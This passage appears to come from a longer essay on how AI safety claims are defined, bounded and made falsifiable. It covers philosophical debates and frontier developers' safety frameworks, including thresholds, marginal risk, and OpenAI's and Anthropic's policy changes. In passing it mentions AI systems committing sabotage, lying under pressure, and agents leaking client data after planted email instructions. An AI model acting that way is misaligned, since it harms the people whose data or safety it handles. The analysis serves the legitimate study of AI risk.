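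Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has widened since AI researchers took the term over from engineers, who were mainly concerned with health, property and the environment. It has widened vertically to cover milder harms, and now extends from severe psychological injury down to low mood and emotional dependence on a chatbot. It has also widened horizontally to cover other kinds of harm, including the risk of human extinction and systemic injustices such as discrimination, which Habli lists among the newer harms. They think the technology is a major cause, because older machines could cause few of these harms.

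Fearnley and Habli don't judge whether broadening the meaning of safety is progress overall. The broader meaning draws attention to real suffering and pushes people who write safety cases to specify which harms they mean. But after the UK's AI summit in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for preventing discrimination and retaining laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli also warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept could become "operationally meaningless".

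Vertical widening makes it harder to stay within a limit because milder harms are more common. Suppose the office agent sends a file to an outsider once in ten million tasks, and to a colleague in the wrong department once in 100,000. If "disclosure" comes to include colleagues, the agent's leak rate rises about a hundredfold, although its behavior hasn't changed. The vendor could raise the limit to match, but that would also permit a hundred times as many leaks to outsiders. Setting a separate limit for each kind of leak would solve this problem.

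Horizontal widening is harder because many of the new harms have no natural unit. The firm can count misdirected emails, but nobody can measure how much of a fall in public trust one chatbot caused. A combined limit would also need a way to weigh, say, a biased hiring decision against a broken leg. Such harms can sometimes be partly measured. One of Khlaaf's examples is a language model whose biased text disproportionately harms some groups. She rates the severity of this hazard as "critical" and its likelihood as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. An assessor could check that likelihood by sampling the model's output, but the sample wouldn't show how much less fair society had become.

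In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise that adds psychological harms to the traditional list but leaves out systemic ones, which they think present "intractable practical challenges" for current safety methods. Fearnley and Habli note that current laws don't define psychological harm, so it isn't easy to handle either. But it happens to particular people, whom researchers can examine and compare with people who didn't use the product.

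The field of AI safety can study every harm that Harding and Kirk-Giannini include, even if each safety claim names one harm and gives one limit for it. The danger is that a vendor will set limits only for the harms it can count and then advertise the whole product as safe.

### Is low risk enough?

Some philosophers doubt that low risk amounts to safety, even when the harm is easy to count. The Society for Risk Analysis calls safety the antonym of risk in a 2018 glossary quoted by Transportstyrelsen, Sweden's transport agency. By this definition, less risk always means more safety. Möller (2005) objects in *Analysing Safety* that this view ignores gaps in knowledge, since every evaluation of risk is only an estimate. Möller, Hansson and Peterson developed the objection in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), arguing that two systems with the same estimated risk are not equally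 safe if one estimate is much less certain.

Engineering practice seems to support this. As Hansson describes, engineers often build a bridge to carry twice its expected maximum load. They do this partly because loads and materials vary, and they can often describe that variation with probabilities. But the margin also protects against faulty theories, unknown ways of failing and human error, for which they usually have no meaningful probabilities.

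Hansson also imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the risk analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would install them anyway, because the analysis might be wrong.

A Bayesian, who treats all uncertainty as probability, can accept the lifeboats without changing the definition of safety. Suppose the analysis gives a one-in-a-billion chance of sinking on each voyage, but the engineer believes there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance of sinking is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the official figure, and at that risk the lifeboats cost about $10 million per life saved. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, similarly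 defends people who distrust expert assurances, arguing that for them the chance that the experts are wrong may be most of the risk.

The weak point in the Bayesian reply is the figure of 1 in 1,000, which the engineer more or less made up. Hansson doubts that a calculation can accurately correct for the possibility that it is wrong. The confidence level in a bounded-risk claim has the same weakness, because it can show that the vendor tested the office agent on enough tasks but not that those tasks resembled the firm's real work. A buyer therefore needs to see the assumptions as well as the number, though the objection doesn't rule out limits on risk.

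Another objection is that a limit on average harm ignores whether people consented to the risk. It treats two hospitals alike if their medical AI systems each injure ten patients a year, even if one hospital's patients knew the risk and chose the system while the other's were never told about it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how unlikely a rights violation must be before imposing the risk of it is no longer a violation itself. If no probability is small enough, a bounded-risk claim can never justify exposing people to a risk they haven't agreed to.

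But requiring everyone's consent would make ordinary life impossible. Drivers put pedestrians at slight risk without asking them, and a single refusal could close a road. Habli instead proposes building fairness into the judgment of what risk is acceptable. The people affected, or representatives they trust, should take part in the decision, and the benefits and residual risk should be distributed equitably. Limits can also apply to each person or to the most exposed group, as the HSE's do, so that a low average doesn't hide a high risk to a few people. These measures don't show that any particular person agreed, but they give the people at risk some say, which they don't have when a company sets its own limit in private, however low that limit is.

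Relying on acceptability has a drawback, because people accept great dangers when the alternatives are worse. Someone who escapes a burning house by climbing down a drainpipe is taking an acceptable risk, but the climb isn't safe. One solution is to set in advance how much risk something can carry and still be called safe, and let people knowingly exceed that limit when the benefit is large enough.

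The remaining objection is about catastrophes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk lists five technical meanings of the word. The standard one in risk analysis is expected harm, the same product used to calculate the office agent's daily losses. By this measure, a yearly chance of one in eight billion that all eight billion people die is equivalent to one death a year. But after a single death, the survivors can investigate and change the rules. In *Confusion over Risk, Yet Again*, a 2017 discussion on a mailing list for system safety engineers, one participant called this equivalence the "risk = expectation fallacy" because irreversible risks differ from reversible ones.

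Another participant asked what the fallacy was, since managing any risk means reducing its probability, its severity or both. That is true, but it doesn't settle how to rank the two kinds of risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a more substantial defense of such calculations, arguing that cost-benefit analysis corrects for biases in how people think about risk. Erman and Möller report that the philosopher Andreas Christiansen accepts part of this argument but thinks its scope is much more limited. People may well overestimate a vivid danger, and a calculation can correct them, but they can also have the facts right and still care more about a loss that nobody could recover from.

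Expected harm is a sensible guide when the same party can absorb a loss and carry on, as a law firm can pay for a leak out of next month's fees. An irreversible catastrophe leaves no later period in which to recover. If its probability is 0.1 percent a year, the chance that it happens is about 10 percent within a century and 63 percent within a thousand years. This is a strong argument against relying on expected harm alone, but a bounded-risk claim can instead cap the probability of the catastrophe, as the HSE does by limiting how often an accident may kill at least 50 people.

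The definitions differ in whether they imply a limit that someone could measure:

| Definition of safety | Implied limit | Could someone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from unacceptable risk (Habli) | Whatever risk is acceptable, with the affected people involved in the decision | Yes, once somebody sets a figure for a countable harm in a stated use |
| Preventing harmful effects on a system's environment (Khlaaf) | None in the definition; the risk assessment supplies severity and probability | Yes, within a defined operational design domain |
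| Avoiding unintended harmful outcomes (Lin and colleagues) | Zero, if read literally | Observers can count failures, but no number of successes establishes zero |
| Staying within a safe set (*Science of Safe AI*) | Zero violations under stated assumptions | Engineers prove it instead, and can test the assumptions |
| Alignment with human intentions or values | None | Only after somebody specifies the intended behavior, and harm from the intent itself stays uncounted |
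| Preventing or reducing any harm from AI (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | None, since it defines a field | No |
| Preventing catastrophes from future AI (the Catastrophic Conception) | None, though a cap on probability would fit | Not directly, because the systems don't exist yet |
| Low risk combined with good knowledge of it (Möller, Hansson and Peterson) | A limit on risk, plus a standard for the evidence | Partly, since unknown ways of failing have no meaningful probability |

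## What AI developers promise in their safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish the rules they would use to decide whether to release a model. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Meta and xAI (which makes Grok). Under these Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company had to set thresholds at which it would deem a model's severe risks "intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

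This is a bounded-risk claim that doesn't specify the bound. The commitments let companies define their thresholds by a model's abilities, by risk estimates or in other ways. None of the five promises an absence of harm. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small.

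### Limits on what a model can do

Most developers use capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that trigger stronger safeguards once a model has them. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering for a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one.

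OpenAI's safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A group of OpenAI's leaders judges what is sufficient, and top management can overrule it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify a level of assurance for its safeguards.

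For Critical models, OpenAI made a more definite commitment to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. That commitment became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead.

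On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its safety framework before it had a Critical model, so the rewrite is not in itself a retreat. But when OpenAI was deciding which safeguards would suffice, it already had a model that needed them and a commercial reason to release it.

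OpenAI has a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it introduced on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The harms it covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion, as in the California law. An attack that killed 200 people would count here but fall well short of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It says it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it doesn't state what probability it would accept.

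Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing about it. When a model reaches one, the lab prepares a safety case before external launch to show that it has reduced the risks to "manageable levels". The lab also warned that its adherence to the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules.

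Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Meta promises to stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" one of the attacks it has identified if Meta cannot reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this a test of marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what other systems and tools already pose. A model that only matched an existing one would seem to pass, however dangerous both were. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 covers malicious use and loss of control, and sets limits on test scores. Companies often revise these documents, so any promise cited from them needs a date.

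| Framework | Harm covered | Key phrase | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or destabilization of global systems | "strong argument" | Capability thresholds, plus a weighing of risk against benefit; marginal risk can justify a decision |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 15, 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "sufficiently minimize" | Capability thresholds, with an exception based on marginal risk |
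| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 28, 2026) | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | "acceptable levels" | Absolute residual risk, judged mainly through capability tiers |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | Severe harm from misuse, misalignment and automated AI research | "manageable levels" | Capability thresholds |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Catastrophes from cyberattacks and from chemical or biological weapons | "uniquely enable" | Capability thresholds based on marginal risk |
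| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use and loss of control | "less than 1 out of 20" | Test scores |

### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic used to promise a limit on absolute risk, meaning the total risk its models pose without comparison to anything else. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective May 14, 2025, described a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy gave no figure for "acceptable", but it matched each capability threshold to the safeguards required. For example, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would need, at minimum, security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing it. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed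 it.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, one of the capability thresholds in the company's safety framework. But Anthropic reported that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would have liked.

Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

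Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on every developer, so one company acting alone can't achieve what all could achieve together. If one careful company paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

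The separation remains in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. For each capability threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a particular catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. For example, once companies rely heavily on AI systems with access to sensitive assets, a developer should argue that those systems won't commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

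Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. In each report, it has to estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Extra conditions apply if Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how much the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

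Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must approve it too. The extra approvals make such a decision harder to take quietly, but the policy doesn't set a level of total risk above which they must refuse approval.

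### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of, among other things, dropping its unilateral commitment, and the texts largely support this charge. Anthropic now describes the old policy as a commitment to reduce absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It no longer promises to hold back when competitors don't, which is when such a promise matters most.

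In Anthropic's defense, it had always treated the policy as open to revision. A footnote in the old version might also have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Some duties to delay remain. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

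These duties depend on information about competitors, and Anthropic expects that it will often have too little to know whether either situation applies. When it can't tell, the policy doesn't require it to wait.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Version 2.2 of its safety framework required security against theft by states for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.4 recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even top-tier states couldn't steal and misuse such a model, but Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious research projects on security, log all critical development work, have AI check the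 logs for threats, test its models' alignment and submit to outside review.

The two thresholds aren't identical, and Anthropic may well be working toward the same level of security. It can also do more than it has promised. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its commitments don't cover, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a delay in training in November. But a voluntary delay gives outsiders less assurance than a duty to delay, since the company can decide differently next time.

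### How small additions become a large risk

Ten developers could each truthfully claim that their model adds little marginal risk while the total risk is high. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that a group attempts a biological attack and would succeed if any AI model helped. Each developer's safeguards fail against such a group half the time, independently of the others, and the group can try all ten models. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 1,000. The group therefore gets help 99.9 percent of the time, and the yearly risk of a catastrophe is about 1 in 100.

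One developer now calculates how much risk its model adds. Without it, the chance that the other nine models would all refuse is 0.5<sup>9</sup>, or about 1 in 500, so the group would still get help 99.8 percent of the time. The developer can truthfully report that its model adds only about 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk. The other nine developers can report the same. If a regulator added the ten figures, it would get 1 in 10,000, a hundredth of the real total.

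The choice of baseline explains the missing risk. The first of these models raised the yearly risk from zero to 1 in 200, the second added 1 in 400, the third 1 in 800, and so on. Each developer now measures against a world that already contains the other nine models, so nobody counts the risk that any one of them could have created alone.

The same example supports Anthropic's argument about collective action. If only one developer makes the costly improvements needed for its safeguards to fail just 1 time in 100, the public is barely safer, because the group still gets help 99.8 percent of the time. If all ten do so, that figure falls to about 10 percent, and the yearly risk falls to about 1 in 1,000.

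But this holds only if the other models are just as capable and as poorly protected. If the other nine developers already had the better safeguards, one careless company would raise the group's chance of getting help from about 9 percent to 54 percent. A marginal-risk claim therefore depends on how well the developer knows its rivals' models and safeguards, and the developer has an incentive to underestimate those safeguards.

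A clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

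The conditions would prevent a lot of harm if only one rival were careless, but they are much weaker if many are. In the example with nine poorly protected rivals, OpenAI could let its failure rate rise from 1 percent to 49 percent and still be slightly more protective than the others. That would increase the group's chance of getting help by less than 0.1 percentage points.

A fixed baseline avoids some of this. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Compared with a world without the other nine models, the tenth developer's model adds 1 in 200, just as the first one did. But the baseline only determines whether a model crosses the threshold. Both companies can still consider their rivals when deciding how to respond.

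Amodei makes the more ambitious marginal claim that a company run as he intends to run Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. His mechanism is a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good safety practices because job candidates and customers reward them. He reports that other companies become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates turn them down over it. He admits that the effect is strongest if Anthropic leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

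This could be true, but nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to check. Even if it is true, the total risk may be too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". A government deciding whether the public should bear the risk from AI needs to know the total risk, while the marginal risk is more useful to a company deciding whether its own withdrawal would help.

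### Proposals for numerical limits

A numerical limit on absolute risk would specify what was left open in Seoul. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies set a maximum acceptable probability for harm of a given severity and use it to help set their capability thresholds. They advise companies to rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions for now, because risk estimates are unreliable. As the estimates improve, the risk limits could guide decisions more directly.

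Suppose, for example, that a developer accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone carry out a biological attack that kills thousands. It estimates that 20 people a year will try to use the model for this and that its safeguards will stop 95 percent of them, so on average one person a year will get through. The model must then be weak enough that this person's chance of success is at most 1 in 10,000, and the developer can look for tests that indicate when a model exceeds that level of capability.

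If 200 people try, the limit on each person's chance of success falls to 1 in 100,000. Developers can't learn how many people will try by testing the model, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate that number, whereas aviation regulators could start from accident statistics. This is the best reason for using capability thresholds, which a developer can check before release by giving the model a set of laboratory problems and seeing how many it solves. A less flattering reason is that critics and courts could hold a published probability against the company.

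Capability thresholds still depend on an unstated estimate of risk. A developer that stops at one level of ability rather than another has implicitly judged the risk below that level to be acceptable. If the developer wrote down the number of attackers it assumed, outsiders could at least dispute it.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, advise companies to set limits despite the poor data and to aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". They propose thresholds for some risks in eight categories, which include discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Most developers' frameworks cover a much narrower range of harm. The researchers don't propose a single maximum probability for all the harms they consider.

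Anthropic has moved away from some of the numbers it once used. Its original policy required a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and a dangerous level of capability. It removed the buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict the buffer's size confidently, according to the changelog of its current policy. When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of the policy, it promised risk reports that "quantify risk", but the August 2026 report rates the risk from misalignment as "low" rather than giving a number.

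The remaining numbers mostly describe abilities. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes doubling the rate of progress. If compute and efficiency together normally improve models ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

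Even a precise threshold can be hard to apply. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, against a threshold of 2.

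None of the frameworks in the table states a maximum probability of catastrophe. xAI comes closest to a numerical rule for releasing a model, but its numbers limit behavior in tests. Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, so a model that lied in 49 percent of the test cases would pass. Outsiders could check both figures, but they can't check a standard such as "acceptable levels".

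## Which safety claims can be proved wrong

When xAI set numerical limits on Grok's test results, it took the risk that a tester would prove it wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a theory is scientific only if a test could prove it wrong. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, sum up his view by saying that a theory must "stick its neck out".

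Popper built on the fact that observations can refute a general statement but can't prove it. Seeing a thousand white swans doesn't prove that all swans are white, but seeing one black swan shows that some aren't. Likewise, one leak refutes the claim that the office agent will never leak client data, but no number of runs without a leak proves it.

If the claim covers only the agent's first twelve months, the firm can prove at the end of them that the agent didn't leak, provided that somebody would have noticed any leak. But the firm has to decide whether to switch the agent on before those twelve months begin, when it doesn't yet have that proof.

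Vague wording can make even an absolute claim impossible to disprove. Herley and van Oorschot use the example that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. Finding a Scotsman who does wouldn't disprove the claim, because the speaker decides who is a true Scotsman. Likewise, a vendor who promises that a "properly configured" agent never leaks can blame every leak on the configuration.

### Why security requirements pile up

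*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) shows that the same asymmetry affects advice about safeguards. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because security concerns the whole future. Ten years without a break-in may only mean that nobody has found the flaw yet.

If a safeguard is necessary, every system without it is insecure. To refute a claim that a safeguard is necessary, someone would have to find a secure system that lacks it. Nobody can do so, because nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but anyone who considers longer passwords necessary can reply that the attack is still to come.

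Experts can retreat to the weaker claim that a safeguard improves security. If a study then finds that people with and without it fare equally well, its defenders can reply that it may be a backup, like lifeboats on a ship that hasn't sunk. They can also say that attackers may have found an easier way in, or that the attack may be too rare for a study of that size to detect a difference. If no result would count against the safeguard, the weaker claim is also unfalsifiable.

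Requirements therefore only increase, because a new or imagined attack can justify adding a safeguard, but no observation can justify removing one. For example, Herley cites a calculation that someone who followed the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorizing 1,362 digits of pi.

The claim that a safeguard is sufficient doesn't have this problem, since one successful attack refutes it. Herley suggests repairing claims of improvement by stating the conditions under which the safeguard should make a visible difference. A consultant might tell the law firm that if outsiders send the agent 1,000 emails with planted instructions, a second filter will at least halve the number of leaks. If the firm runs the test and the filter makes no difference, it has a reason to remove the filter. If the consultant says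 only that the agent is "not secure" without a second filter, the firm has no such test, and the consultant can use the same claim to recommend a third.

A limit on risk also lets a firm justify dropping a safeguard. If the firm removes a filter and stays within the limit, it can show that it didn't need the filter to meet that limit.

### How a limit on risk can escape refutation

Bounded-risk claims have problems too, because a probability doesn't strictly rule anything out. An agent that leaks at exactly the promised rate of one in ten million tasks will leak about 36 times in an average year. If leaks are independent, it will leak 40 or more times in about three years out of ten, so 40 leaks wouldn't prove that the vendor broke the promise. Even 60 or more leaks, which would occur in about one year in 4,000, are logically compatible with the claim, so the vendor could blame bad luck.

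Popper recognized this difficulty and thought scientists have to agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations. The firm and the vendor could agree, for example, that 48 or more leaks in a year refute the claim. An agent whose true leak rate is exactly at the promised limit would fail in about 4 percent of years, while one that leaked 20 percent more often than promised would still pass in about 70 percent. A lower cutoff would fail more of the agents that exceed the limit, but also more of those that meet it. The parties have to choose the cutoff before they see the count, or each will choose the one that suits it.

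Many safety claims use words instead of numbers, and readers disagree widely about what those words mean. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople understand words for medical risks. On average, people took "rare" to mean about 10 percent, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 80 percent. The European Commission's drug-label guidelines reserve the word for side effects that occur in 0.01 to 0.1 percent of patients.

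"Low" is no clearer. One health authority recommended using "low" only for medical risks below 0.01 percent, but *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that students and even doctors think of low risks as 5 to 10 percent. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier research and puts "low chance" at 28 percent and "very low chance" at 14 percent, although both figures are based on few responses. By those figures, Anthropic doubled its estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 28 percent when it raised its rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic surely didn't mean that, but readers can't tell from the word alone what it did mean.

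Readers understand a probability phrase better when a number appears beside it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. When the sentences used only words, people's ranges overlapped with the official ranges for those phrases by 32 percent on average. The overlap rose to 66 percent when the official range followed the phrase in brackets. Putting the range behind a link or in a pop-up label helped much less.

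A developer can express doubt with a wide range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 per year", and readers can still tell that the range excludes 28 percent. This addresses the concern of some writers, who prefer words because a number suggests more precision than they have.

A catastrophe would refute the claim that its risk is low, but years without one are weak evidence for the claim. Suppose a developer puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 and a critic puts it at 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9 percent if the developer is right and 90 percent if the critic is, so such a decade would barely favor the developer's estimate.

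The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, calling estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence "not meaningful" because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes this passage from their book *AI Snake Oil*. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no record of such catastrophes exists, but a catastrophe usually needs several things to go wrong first, and people can collect data on those.

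### Six forms of claim

The vendor of the office agent could choose among at least six forms of claim, each with its own way to avoid refutation:

| Form of claim | Example | What would refute it | How the vendor could hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | "The agent will not disclose client data" | One leak | Define "disclose" narrowly, or blame the user |
| Low risk | "The risk of disclosure is low" | Nothing definite | Never say what "low" means |
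| Numerical limit | "At most one leak in ten million tasks" | More leaks than a cutoff agreed in advance | Leave out the cutoff, or count only the leaks that clients report |
| Lack of a dangerous capability | "The agent cannot get into the payroll system" | One demonstration that it can | Test it half-heartedly, or say that the demonstration used unusual tools |
| No worse than a baseline | "The agent leaks no more often than a clerk" | A fair comparison in which it leaks more by an agreed margin | Pick careless clerks, or a baseline that nobody has measured |
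| Process followed | "We completed every test in our safety policy before release" | A record of a skipped test | Write a policy that requires very little |

The last claim is the easiest to check, but it is also the least informative because it would be true even if the agent leaked every day. The capability claim is more useful, but a failed attempt to refute it is weak evidence unless the testers were skilled and tried hard. The firm can rule out several of these hedges if the contract defines a leak, fixes the cutoff, and requires measuring the clerks' leak rate before the agent is deployed.

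Outsiders often can't run the test that would refute a developer's claim. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) give the example "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts". Developers who make such claims often withhold the prompts and the instructions for scoring the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that publishing some tests would help people build weapons, so they propose confidential review for those. If confidential review is impossible, they would let researchers mention the result in a paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold.

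### Ways to make claims refutable

One remedy is to name precursors, which are less harmful events that should become more frequent if a catastrophe is becoming more likely. Suppose the vendor claims that the agent will send out the firm's entire client file at most once in ten billion tasks, or about once in 27 years, which is too long to wait to test the claim. If the outgoing-mail filter stops 99 of every 100 emails containing the file, the claim implies that the agent will try to send it at most once in 100 million tasks, or about once in three months. If the filter blocks 20 attempts in three months, the firm can reject the claim, very possibly before the file leaks.

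This works only if the filter stops the whole file as reliably as the vendor assumed. And if the filter blocks nothing, the file might still leave by a route that bypasses it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) finds the same limitation in a mathematical safety argument for an AI that only makes predictions. Part of the remaining risk can't be computed in practice, and experiments can refute the claim that this part is small but can't certify it on their own.

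Developers can also look for precursors in a model's capabilities. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, criticizes the frameworks in general in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) but praises Anthropic's emphasis on precursor capabilities. MIRI's reason is that no test can be fully trusted to reveal everything a model can do.

A precursor is more useful if the firm decides beforehand how it will respond. It might commit in writing to switch the agent off after five blocked attempts in a month and let only the directors switch it back on. Similarly, researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect the data. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, values such norms because everybody has biases and conflicts of interest, and outsiders can check whether someone followed a norm more easily than they can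 judge that person's virtue. If OpenAI had fixed its response in advance, it might have avoided its conflict of interest when it chose safeguards for Astra.

The other remedy is to check many probabilities together for calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as forecast. Suppose a developer publishes 100 forecasts, each giving a particular precursor a 2 percent chance of occurring within six months. If one precursor occurs, that proves little, since about two should. But if nine occur, the developer has been overconfident, because with accurate and independent forecasts, nine or more would occur in only about one in 5,000 such sets.

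The forecasts may not be independent. If a single cause, such as a faulty software update, produced all nine events, they would be weaker evidence. A developer could also pad the list with events that everyone knows won't happen, so an outsider should choose them. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the developer can judge a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. A poor score would be more informative, because the public has little reason to trust estimates of rare events from a developer that misjudges common ones.

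### Arguments in AI safety cases

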